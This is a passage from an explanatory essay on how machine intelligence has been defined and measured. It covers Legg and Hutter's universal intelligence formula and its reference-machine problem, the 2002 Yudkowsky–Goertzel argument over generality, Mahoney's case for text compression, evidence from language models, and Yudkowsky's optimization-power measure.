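They still had to combine an agent's results in infinitely many environments into one number. They could not weight all of the environments equally, because equal weights on infinitely many items cannot add up to a finite total. Instead they relied on Occam's razor, the principle that among explanations which fit the evidence, the simplest is preferable. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Since we think it intelligent to bet on simple patterns, Legg and Hutter gave simple environments the most weight. The result was their universal intelligence measure:

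Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, described by a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment, described by a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.
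- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The sign Σ tells us to add up the results for every environment in the set.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of program.
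- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.

Legg and Hutter capped the total reward so that they would not have to choose how long a test should last. The length of a test can change which agent scores higher. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another spends eighty rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1 every time. After a hundred rounds the first has 90 points and the second only 36, but after a thousand the explorer leads by 936 to 900. With the cap, each environment's own schedule of rewards determines how much early success counts.

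Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter replied that they were offering a definition, not a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every regularity, but statisticians still test for many of them. In the same way, a tester could generate a large sample of environments, try the agent in each and weight each score by the length of the environment's program. This is close to what the subscriber with the thousand tasks had proposed, except that a rule chooses the tasks.

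Even without exact scores, some rankings are clear. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, would score very low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue would fail in almost every other. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of what it has seen and done and which actions were rewarded. AIXI gets the highest possible score, as expected, since the measure was derived from Hutter's work on AIXI. Legg and Hutter were unsure where to rank people. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses, and they thought some learning algorithms might score as well as a person.

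Audiences did not always engage with the details. According to Legg and Hutter, the most common criticism of their definition was that it was obviously false, and the second most common was that it was obviously true and everybody already knew it. One of the pair once chased a critic out of a conference centre and down the street, begging for a reason, but none of the people who found the definition obviously false could explain why.

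### How the choice of computer can change the ranking

A more serious objection is that the complexity of an environment depends partly on the reference machine, the computer used to measure it. A chess program is shorter on a computer that has chess built in than on one that doesn't. Suppose there are only three environments and two agents. The specialist does perfectly in environment A and fails in the other two, while the generalist earns 0.6 in all three.

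| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.25 | about 0.244 |

The specialist wins narrowly. On another computer, the shortest program for A might take three bits and the shortest for B two. The specialist's score would then fall to 0.125, while the generalist's would stay at about 0.244 because it earns the same in A as in B. The generalist would now rank higher, although neither agent has changed.

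Legg and Hutter admitted that relative intelligence can change with the reference machine and that nobody had found an elegant solution. Any universal computer can imitate any other by first running a translation program, so switching computers can lengthen the shortest program for an environment by no more than the length of the translator. Legg and Hutter expected the translator to be short for any reasonable pair of machines, but in the example a difference of one bit was enough to reverse the order. They suggested allowing only very simple reference machines, and they expected the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents that cope with a wide range of environments.

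Hibbard (2008) proved an extreme case of this problem in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*. For any environment, there is a universal computer that gives that environment a weight of one half and all the others together as little weight as one likes. His construction changes how an ordinary universal computer reads programs. The one-bit program "1" produces the favoured environment, which therefore has a weight of one half. Programs that begin with between one and some chosen number of zeros, followed by a 1, never finish. Any program for the original computer still runs if it is preceded by one more zero than that number. If the chosen number is twenty, all the other environments together have a weight of less than one millionth.

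Applying this recipe to chess would produce a universal intelligence measure that is almost entirely a chess test, and Deep Blue would outrank any person it could reliably beat. Hibbard described an environment that holds a table of AIXI's early moves and gives AIXI no reward for any of them, while a rival agent gets full reward. On a reference machine that favours this environment, the rival could score higher than even AIXI, the supposedly perfect agent, provided AIXI's design still relies on the original machine.

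Hibbard tested equal weighting of environments in a simplified model with a finite number of environments, in which the environment never returns to exactly the same state. He found that if every environment of a given size gets equal weight, all agents come out equally intelligent, because the past then carries no information about the future. A measure can therefore distinguish between agents only if somebody decides that some environments matter more. He also questioned Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, which favors short programs as answers. He argued that the programs in their measure serve as questions, and that longer programs are harder questions. He proposed writing environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because the physical world behaves in a roughly numerical way, and setting both a minimum and a maximum program length.

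An agent that does better than another in every environment gets the higher score on any reference machine, because all the weights are positive. The choice of machine matters when each agent is better at something, as with the specialist and the generalist, and with most pairs of real machines and people. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, separates comparing intelligence from measuring it. People can sometimes say that one system is more intelligent than another even if intelligence has no natural unit, and some pairs may have no order.

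People who argued about AI risk often assumed such an order existed. A recent philosophical paper, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, points out that a graph of intelligence rising exponentially over time needs a vertical axis on which all intelligences have a place. Hibbard's proof doesn't rule out such an axis or show that machines can't become dangerous. A machine that outdid people at science, persuasion and engineering would be just as powerful if it scored low under a particular reference machine. But anyone who draws the curve should say which environments they are counting.

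### Is the definition circular?

Loosemore's first charge combined two complaints. One was that nobody can explain "goal" without bringing in "intelligence". That would make the definition circular, but Legg and Hutter's formula avoids the problem. In their account the goal is to collect reward, reward is a number that arrives with each observation, and neither idea depends on what intelligence is.

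His other complaint was that only an intelligent being can recognise a goal. Wang agreed, but denied that this made the definition circular. I think most readers would accept his reasoning for definitions of other words.

 It takes an intelligent being to recognise a triangle too, but geometry is not circular.

Loosemore did have a point about judgement, however, because somebody or something has to determine which situations earn a reward. Legg and Hutter conceded that reward is an interpretation of the state of the environment, and that rewards for particular agents are not built into the universe. They thought a more accurate picture would include a separate goal system, which would interpret the environment and reward the agent accordingly. Their formula avoids the choice of a single goal by summing over every computable way of handing out rewards. Somebody must still choose the reference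 machine, which determines how much each goal counts, so the weights still depend on the kind of judgement that Loosemore detected in the word "goal".

Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* summarises a 2016 essay in which Sutton, a leading researcher on reinforcement learning, applied an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to the definition of intelligence. Sutton began with the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition, "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and asked how we can tell whether something, such as a thermostat, has a goal. On Dennett's account, a system has a goal when it is useful to understand its behaviour that way. Whether a system has a goal therefore depends partly on who is observing it, as Loosemore had said.

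But an observer can be wrong about which goal it is useful to assume. Someone who assumes that a chess program is trying to win will predict that it takes an undefended queen, and will usually be right. Anyone can check that this assumption predicts the program's moves better than assuming that it is trying to lose. So Loosemore was right that goals depend on an interpreter, but a definition that mentions them isn't necessarily empty. His charge of circularity fails, at least against Legg and Hutter's version. It works better against Goertzel's example of good grades, because Goertzel had not said how to turn that goal into something a program could score.

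The objection that this definition is too broad is mostly a disagreement about how to use the word "intelligence". Legg and Hutter would give a thermostat a tiny score and Wang would give it none, but they would agree about everything a thermostat does.

None of this restricts what the goal may be. In a later exchange, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Goertzel said that a system could be intelligent whatever its goal was, as long as the goal was complex and the system achieved it. The goal might even be to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He found this separation of goals from methods very useful in his own AGI work. But he also felt that the Mickey Mouse goal was stupid and somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos", and he wanted an account of intelligence that could explain why. If he had built that feeling into the definition, such a machine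 would no longer have counted as fully intelligent, but it would have been just as capable of achieving its goal.

### Whether to assume unlimited computing power

AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible by Legg and Hutter's definition, but not intelligent at all by Wang's, because it never has to work with insufficient resources. Yet they agreed about what AIXI would do, and that nobody could build it. Their disagreement about AIXI was only over whether to call it "intelligent".

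Legg and Hutter thought it was "either superfluous, or wrong" to put limited resources into the definition. They argued that if every real machine has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention them. And if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to say that the resulting machines were not intelligent. They added that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. The 2011 chapter that followed Yudkowsky in dividing optimization power by resources took the opposite view.

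This part of the argument is also about the word "intelligence." Legg and Hutter thought efficiency was important. They said a key goal of AI was to find the algorithms that achieve the most intelligence for a given amount of computing. Wang could have accepted that statement if it had used a different word for "intelligence."

The remaining disagreement is about how to do research. Legg and Hutter thought it best to describe the ideal agent first, as cleanly as possible, and then look for practical approximations. Wang thought that limited time and memory shape a mind from the start, because a system that cannot consider everything has to decide what to ignore, when to stop thinking and perhaps what to forget. In his exchange with Tintner, he had asked whether an AGI should forget at the human rate, have some function of forgetting, or remember everything. With unlimited memory and time,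 the question hardly arises, and a researcher who starts from AIXI might never ask it. *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)* contains a similar complaint from one writer, who called Hutter's work "great stuff" but subtly misleading, because its unstated assumptions led people to ignore things they should have looked at more critically.

Hibbard sided with Wang, arguing that a measure of intelligence should fit a finite world. He cited an estimate that the universe contains no more than 10<sup>90</sup> bits of information. Thórisson (2020) agreed with Wang that definitions affect how scientists study things, and that premature ones can mislead them. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) thought that Wang's definition captured many key components of intelligence but should give slightly more weight to success at tasks, which would bring it a little closer to Legg and Hutter's.

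People could have turned this disagreement into forecasts. Wang's view implied that the first broadly capable machines would come from designs centred on scarcity, with little contribution from work on ideal agents. Legg and Hutter's implied that the theory of ideal agents would at least point towards methods that worked.

The results so far favour neither side clearly. Large language models are not descendants of NARS, and nobody builds them by searching through all possible programs, as AIXItl would. But their success lends support to one idea from the theoretical side. Legg and Hutter described a proposal by Matt Mahoney to replace the Turing test with a test of text compression. A program that compresses text well must be good at predicting it, and a program that could predict human dialogue extremely well could pass a Turing test. The best compressors of the time needed about 1.5 bits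 per character of English, and people managed about 1. Legg and Hutter reported the criticism that a powerful compressor might not easily turn into a general-purpose AI. Language models, which are trained largely to predict text, can now do many other things.

This only modestly supports starting with the ideal agent, since engineers had other reasons to train programs on text, and prediction became powerful only with a great deal of computing. Wang's questions about scarcity also remain, because developers still have to decide how much a model should keep in memory and how long it should work on a problem.

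The ideal agent is still used, mainly as a theoretical limit. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes a continuum of machine intelligence that ends in what it calls Universal AI. But such a limit doesn't show how close a real machine will come to it, or how soon, and people worried about the danger needed to know both.

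## Generality, and whether a simple learning method could produce it

Legg and Hutter's measure gives a high score to an agent that does well in many environments, but it isn't a method for building one. In April 2002, five years before the journal published their formula, Yudkowsky and Goertzel argued on SL4 about whether existing techniques, such as neural networks, possessed general intelligence. The argument appeared to be about the words "generic" and "general", but it also raised the factual question of whether a simple learning method could give a machine broad abilities, given enough data and computing power.

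### The SL4 exchange of April 2002

The thread was about *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a paper Yudkowsky had written for Goertzel's book. It described general intelligence as a "supersystem" of specialised processes that depend on one another, and sorted them into five levels, from program code up to deliberation. Anyone who believes this will expect little from a single technique. In the thread, Yudkowsky called evolution, search trees and neural networks "generic". He wrote that people can apply these techniques to any problem, but that the techniques usually solve only a tiny fraction of its special cases, and people working on AI projects then imagine that they have solved the whole problem.

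Goertzel disagreed, and thought that any "black-box global optimization algorithm" had a kind of general intelligence. Such an algorithm improves its answers by trying them and seeing how well they score, without any knowledge of why. He included evolution and some neural networks and search methods. He considered them inefficient, since a human brain achieves far more general intelligence with the same space and time. He defined general intelligence much as he had to Hales in January, but with complex problems in place of complex goals, and added that Yudkowsky might mean something else by the term.

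Yudkowsky (2002), in *Patterns and intelligence*, agreed that he did, and traced their different intuitions to different definitions of a pattern. For Goertzel, a pattern was "a representation as something simpler". The complexity of a string of ones and zeros, X, is again the size of the smallest program that prints it. If another string, Y, resembles X but has a lower complexity, then Y is a pattern in X. For example, if a million digits alternate between 0 and 1 with a few misprints, the perfect alternation is a pattern in that string, because a very short program prints it.

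Yudkowsky focused instead on computation. He defined Y as a pattern in X if Y gives a useful approximation to X and takes less computation to produce. He avoided the word "similar" because he couldn't think of a definition of it that was useful for intelligence. Two programs can compute the same sequence of numbers in quite different ways, and either can replace the other. A program with one instruction blanked out looks almost identical to the original but may be worthless.

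Something simple can still take a lot of computation. A few lines of code are enough to find the ten-millionth prime number, but a computer running them has to work through many smaller numbers first. A printed table of primes would be less simple and fill many shelves, but looking up the answer would take little work.

According to Yudkowsky, this was why he saw neural networks as merely generic while Goertzel saw them as general. The recipe for a neural network is short, so by Goertzel's standard it is a strong pattern. But Yudkowsky thought it did not make problems much easier to solve. To count as general, it would have to do that for a wide range of problems, not just make them "theoretically solvable given unlimited computing power".

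His other example was the 1997 chess match in which Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's method of searching through possible moves is far simpler than whatever happens in Kasparov's head, so it had the stronger chess pattern by the simplicity standard. But Kasparov's was enormously stronger when judged by how much searching each needed. Yudkowsky wrote that the two were roughly evenly matched when Kasparov was searching 1.8 moves per second and Deep Blue 2 billion. His figure for Deep Blue is about ten times too high, since IBM put the machine's speed at about 200 million positions a second. The argument still holds, because Deep Blue examined more than a hundred million positions for each one Kasparov considered.

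The argument was over whether Deep Blue was intelligent, not how it played. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had told his students in 1996 that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans. After the match, McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, noted that many people were rushing to explain that the machine was not actually intelligent. Yudkowsky took that side in 1999 and called the win "simply brute force". By 2002, Yudkowsky had a better argument, based on the number of positions a player has to examine, which people can look up and correct.

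### The quarrel as a forecast

If Yudkowsky and Goertzel had avoided the words "general", "generic", "intelligence" and "pattern", they would have agreed that people can apply a neural network to almost any problem, that the networks of 2002 used far too much computing for what they achieved, and that brains did much better. The remaining question would have been how much computing a neural network needed to do a large share of what people do, and whether anyone would ever be able to afford it.

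Neither of them gave a figure, but their argument suggests a forecast on which they could have bet:

*With an affordable amount of computing, a neural network that learns by one general method will become able to do a wide range of tasks for which nobody trained it separately.*

Yudkowsky's description of neural networks suggests that he would have thought it unlikely that a simple learning method could produce generality. Goertzel's remarks were more compatible with the idea, because he thought the networks' problem was inefficiency, which matters less as computers get cheaper. But he probably wouldn't have had much confidence in it either, since he was building Novamente to his own design rather than enlarging a neural network.

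Even then, part of the disagreement would have been about words, because "neural network" can mean either the learning method or the trained network it produces. Evolution was generic in Yudkowsky's sense, yet it produced human brains, which he considered general. So a method with no built-in knowledge of any particular problem can, given enough resources, produce something that makes many problems easier. Yudkowsky was right about the method, since an untrained network is useless at everything, but the forecast is about the trained network.

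### Why prediction and compression are the same task

Matt Mahoney made the most specific argument that a simple method would be enough. He took part in Goertzel's lists, and Legg and Hutter had discussed his compression test. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahoney (1999) observed that answering "What are roses?" seems to require the same knowledge of the world as filling in the blank in "Roses are ___". If so, a program that fills in blanks well enough must have that knowledge, and anyone can measure how well it does by using it to compress text.

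To see why, imagine sending the words "roses are red" in binary digits, or bits, to someone who has the same prediction program as you. Before each word, the program gives every possible next word a probability. A good code uses fewer bits for more likely words. The ideal length for a word with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2, two for 1/4 and three for 1/8. The table compares two imaginary programs.

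| Next word | Program A's probability | Bits | Program B's probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| roses | 1/16 | 4 | 1/16 | 4 |
| are | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 2 |
| red | 1/2 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Whole message | 1/64 | 6 | 1/512 | 9 |

Program A predicts better, so it needs three fewer bits. Doubling the probability of the word that actually comes next saves one bit (He, 2026, *tufazip*). Developers train language models to minimise this number of bits, averaged over a huge amount of text. They call the average the loss, or log-perplexity, and usually compute it with natural logarithms, which only changes the unit.

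Arithmetic coding turns the probabilities into a message. It divides the numbers from 0 to 1 among the possible first letters, giving likelier letters longer stretches. Then it divides the stretch for the message's first letter among the possible second letters, and so on. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the word "AIXI", where A gets the stretch from 0 to 0.45 and AI the stretch from 0.09 to 0.36. The program sends just enough bits to pick out the final stretch, which is seven in this example. The receiver runs the same predictions and retraces the steps.

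An ordinary compressor such as gzip can also serve as a predictor. Someone can try each possible next letter and check how much longer the compressed file becomes. The less a letter adds to the file, the more likely it is predicted to be.

### From prediction to the Turing test

Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, argued that perfect prediction would be enough to pass the Turing test. Let P be a rule that gives the probability that a person would write any given string of text. For a question *q* and an answer *a*, the probability of the answer given the question is

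P(*a* | *q*) = P(*qa*) ÷ P(*q*)

where *qa* is the question followed by the answer. If a question has a probability of ten in a billion, and the same question followed by "flowers" has a probability of six in a billion, then the machine should answer "flowers" 60% of the time. By construction, its answers would follow the same distribution as a person's, and a judge could not tell them apart. Mahoney first assumed that the judge and the human contestant share the same P. He then argued that dropping the assumption only helps the machine, because a judge who expects people to vary will excuse small differences.

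The argument is sound for a perfect predictor, but little follows from it about an imperfect one. A textbook of 500,000 characters might end with a hard question and eight possible answers. At one bit per character, the book takes about 500,000 bits to encode. A program that can only guess the answer needs three bits to encode it, and one that can work it out needs almost none. Solving the problem reduces the total by only about three bits in half a million, so two programs with nearly equal scores could differ greatly in what they can do.

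In 2006 Mahoney turned his argument into a contest. He set programmers a benchmark, which was to compress the first billion bytes of the English Wikipedia as it stood on 3 March of that year. Hutter funded a prize for the same task, and Mahoney's *About the Test Data* records that the Hutter Prize used the first hundred million bytes. Mahoney chose a billion for the benchmark partly because that is about how much language a person gets through in a lifetime of reading, writing, talking or listening for several hours a day. The compressed file has to restore the original exactly, and the score includes the size of the program that restores it. Otherwise, a contestant could hide a copy of Wikipedia inside the program and submit an empty file.

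Mahoney answered several objections, including that people are intelligent but can't compress text. He replied that people can do the hard part, which is knowing that "roses are red" is more likely than "roses are rod". The rest is bookkeeping, which is easy for computers. People can't do it because the compressor and decompressor have to calculate exactly the same probabilities, and no two people would.

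Another objection was that people remember the gist of what they read and forget the wording, so a test of intelligence should allow a compressor to do the same. Mahoney answered that human judges would then have to decide whether the restored text meant the same thing. Discarding the wording would also save very little, since specifying one of a thousand ways to write a sentence takes only about ten bits.

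Mahoney was less certain about whether a program could learn what it needed from text alone. People learn that the sky is blue by looking at it, but he pointed out that a blind person who has been told can also say what color it is. He couldn't think of a verbal test for knowledge that can't be acquired verbally. Still, he called it an open question. He also said it was "not known" whether the benchmark would lead to AI, because solving language modelling is different from building a useful model.

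### What large predictors turned out to do

The best-known early evidence came in 2020 from GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Brown and colleagues, described the model. After training it to predict text, OpenAI's researchers gave it written tasks, often with a few worked examples, and did no further training. It could translate, answer trivia questions and do some arithmetic. It got about 80% of three-digit additions right, while a version with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10%. GPT-3 was weak by today's standards, but nobody had trained it separately to add or translate, so it was the sort of result that the forecast called for.

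Delétang and colleagues, including Hutter, tested language models as compressors on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale patches of photographs, and recorded speech. They cut the data into 2,048-byte pieces for the neural networks and used arithmetic coding to turn each network's predictions into a compressed file. The table gives some of the results as percentages of the original size, so lower is better. The figures for the standard compressors, PNG and FLAC, are for whole files.

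| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNG, made for images | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC, made for sound | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small network that had seen only Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla, a large language model | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The small network was good at compressing the one kind of data it was trained on, but it more than doubled the length of everything else. Chinchilla was trained on websites, books and code, but it beat the specialised programs on photographs and speech as well. (The paper's abstract gives slightly better figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% and 16.4% of the original size.) Delétang and colleagues thought it possible but unlikely that some websites in the training data contained images or sounds written out as text.

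This experiment comes close to measuring generality in Goertzel's sense, since anyone who already has Chinchilla can describe many unfamiliar things more briefly. But it doesn't measure generality in Yudkowsky's sense, because a compression rate doesn't reflect how much computing the compression takes, and Chinchilla needs far more than PNG. If Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters are added to the file, as the Hutter Prize would require, its compressed Wikipedia is 140 times as large as the original. A large network can save space overall only if it compresses vastly more than one gigabyte.

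The contest rules therefore excluded the kind of system that did most to support Mahoney's argument. Small networks can still do well on his benchmark. In September 2026 Tommy He took second place with a 163-million-parameter network that keeps learning as it works through the file. It compressed the billion bytes to about 105 million, including the decoder, or 0.84 bits per character. That is lower than the roughly one bit Mahoney had estimated for human predictions of plain English. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the Wikipedia file contains easily predicted formatting tags, and Mahoney noted that nobody had measured how well people would do on it. Even so, a program can beat his estimate and be useful only for compressing one file.

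In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models that compress text better also score higher on tests. They took 31 public models from different organisations and measured the average number of bits each needed per character of recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers. They chose recent text because the models were less likely to have seen it in training. They compared these averages with the models' scores on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. The correlation was −0.93, where −1 would mean that the points lay exactly on a falling straight line. A line fitted to the points predicted a model's average score from its compression alone, with a typical error of about three percentage points.

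This is strong support for Mahoney, with some limits. The relation was much weaker when the text did not match the test, for example when Huang and colleagues compared compression of ordinary web pages with scores in mathematics. They left the Qwen models out of the mathematics comparison because those models had probably been trained on some of the test questions. They also studied only "base" models, before the further training that turns them into assistants. A critic like Loosemore could have rejected their use of average benchmark scores as the measure of intelligence, but would still have had to explain why the relation was so close to linear.

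Bits per character also don't show which skills a model has. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Neubig, 2026) tracked when models from four families could first do various simple tasks, such as changing the form of a word or working out what a pronoun refers to. The models learned the tasks in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.81, and usually learned a combined task after its parts. In 2002 Yudkowsky had proposed measuring something very similar, the degree to which hard problems become solvable after a system has solved the easy ones. Simple training on text seems to produce that progression without a programmer arranging it, although the largest of these models was small by current standards.

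### Loss as a measure of intelligence

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, stated Mahoney's idea as a description of the whole industry. He wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that modern AI methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from "training a compressor (or, equivalently, predictor)" on a very large body of data. He proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, and published OpenAI's own record. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of their training. The models' loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did before.

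The same record shows that loss misses much of the progress in language models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, though models improved rapidly in that time. On an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, the score of OpenAI's leading model rose from 147 in April 2025 to 155 that December. Mowshowitz credits nearly all of OpenAI's progress in this period to later stages of training and to models that reason at length before they answer.

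Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also points out that loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Kaplan, chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, still calls loss an excellent research tool and uses it to forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly says that the first stage gives a model its knowledge and later training lets the model access it.

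So prediction alone did not produce today's systems. But reinforcement learning is also a simple, general method, which rewards a model for success without specifying how to succeed. Modern training combines two processes that are "generic" in Yudkowsky's sense, and still looks nothing like the specialised supersystem in his 2002 paper. I think this outcome counts against his view, though he never quite predicted that such methods would fail. Goertzel's complaint about waste has held up better, since the method worked only after companies spent enormous amounts on computing.

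A low loss is not necessary for ability either. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) warns that a company could game a limit on perplexity, since somebody could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably score badly on ordinary text because it would give every Z a very low probability. If He's compressor can predict well without being useful, and this model could be useful despite its high loss, then Mahoney's equivalence holds only for the ideal predictor. For real models, prediction and ability are closely correlated among systems that developers build in similar ways.

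Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment on OpenAI's chart that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted" which abilities would appear at which level of loss. The comment fairly describes both sides of the old argument. Mahoney had said what a perfect predictor could do, but had no scale for what imperfect predictors, the only kind anyone has built, could do at each level of accuracy.

### A general factor in the scores

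Psychologists have known for more than a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, a statistical method, can summarise this tendency in one number per person, the general factor. If language models showed the same tendency, it would suggest that simple training improves many abilities together.

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), analysed the scores of 591 models on twelve tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Models that did well on one test generally did well on the rest, and the scores were consistent with a general factor. Larger models scored higher on this factor, though the gains shrank as size increased. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflected intelligence or only achievement, roughly the distinction Tintner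 had urged on Wang in 2007.

Epoch AI's index also places every model on a single scale, but it can't show that the general factor exists, because building it that way assumes that one number is a reasonable summary. The index is useful if the factor does exist.

A general factor also doesn't prove that models contain one central ability. If someone tested children aged four to sixteen in reading, running and drawing, the scores would rise and fall together, mainly because older children are better at all three. Models differ in size and training much as those children differ in age, so their scores could rise and fall together without a central ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that many small, separate abilities would also produce a general factor, as long as each test drew on many of them and the tests overlapped. Yudkowsky's supersystem of specialised processes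 might produce a general factor for the same reason.

The factor also depends on which tests the researchers include. Nobody can infer from twelve written tests how a model will run a company or control a robot, or what it will try to do.

### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025 two leading researchers argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, who had won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that the concept was "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on social media that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder reported both sides in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

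LeCun argued that people say "general intelligence" when they mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general only to humans. He gave the example of chess, which people play terribly compared with machines because they lack the memory to search through many possible moves. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but wrote that a system with a general architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thought that brains and today's large AI models came close to this. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all.

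Without the term "general intelligence", LeCun and Hassabis would have trouble finding anything about people to disagree on. Both accept that human memory is limited, that machines play better chess, and that a finite mind can't be equally good at everything. LeCun seems to call a mind general only if it has no such weaknesses, whereas Hassabis calls it general if it could in principle learn anything. This part of their dispute is about what "general" means, and it repeats the one from 2002. Hassabis's standard allows unlimited time and memory, which makes it close to what Yudkowsky had called "generic". It is therefore open to Yudkowsky's objection that a system that could learn anything eventually may still be unable to learn much in the time available.

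Their disagreement about machines is harder to resolve. LeCun said that language models would not reach human level by "tokenizing the world", or breaking it into pieces for a model to predict, because the real world is far more complicated than text. This returns to Mahoney's open question of how much a program can learn without looking at the sky. But a month later, Fortune (2026) reported from Davos that both men had said language models as they stood were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis thought current systems were "nowhere near" it.

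LeCun has since said that language models are not intelligent, because real intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without prior training, as The Decoder reported. People can test for this if they agree beforehand which problems are new. The two camps also differ over dates. LeCun called people who expected AGI within a year or two "completely delusional". In the same month Legg, Hassabis's cofounder at DeepMind, said that a "minimal AGI", able to handle many human mental tasks, could arrive as early as 2028. LeCun could accept or reject that forecast without deciding whether general intelligence exists.

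## Optimization power and the intelligence explosion

LeCun could judge Legg's forecast for 2028 without defining intelligence. The forecast that worried people most in the early debates is harder to judge that way, because intelligence is both what grows and what causes the growth. The statistician I. J. Good made that forecast in the 1960s, in a passage that *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* quotes. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

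In late October 2008 Yudkowsky defined the intelligence in "intelligence explosion" as "efficient cross-domain optimization". The 2011 chapter on tabooing "intelligence" uses his phrase. "Cross-domain" means that the system can steer events in many kinds of situation. Yudkowsky had also explained how to measure optimization, but several readers of Overcoming Bias, including Hanson, Legg and the philosopher Toby Ord, thought the measure was flawed.

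### Counting outcomes

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, started from a Toyota Corolla. It contains something like 10<sup>29</sup> atoms, and almost any other arrangement of them would not be a car at all. Most of the arrangements that would still be vehicles would be worse ones, for instance because someone had scrambled the parts of the air conditioner. The designers therefore hit a very small target in a very large space, and Yudkowsky proposed to measure what they had done by how small the target was. The calculation has four steps:

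1. List the possible outcomes and decide how much each one counts.
2. Rank them by the system's own preferences.
3. Add up the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system reached, including that one.
4. Divide the total for all outcomes by this figure, and take the logarithm to base 2.

Take a panel of ten switches, each of which can be on or off. It has 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible settings, and we can count them all equally. A machine that prefers some settings to others leaves the panel in its fourth favourite. Four settings are at least as good by the machine's own ranking, so it exerted

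log₂(1024 ÷ 4) = log₂ 256 = 8 bits

of optimization power. Somebody flipping the switches at random would do as well about once in 256 tries. The machine would have scored 10 bits for its favourite setting, and only 1 bit for a setting halfway down the ranking. A one-in-a-million result is worth 19.9 bits, as *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) works out.

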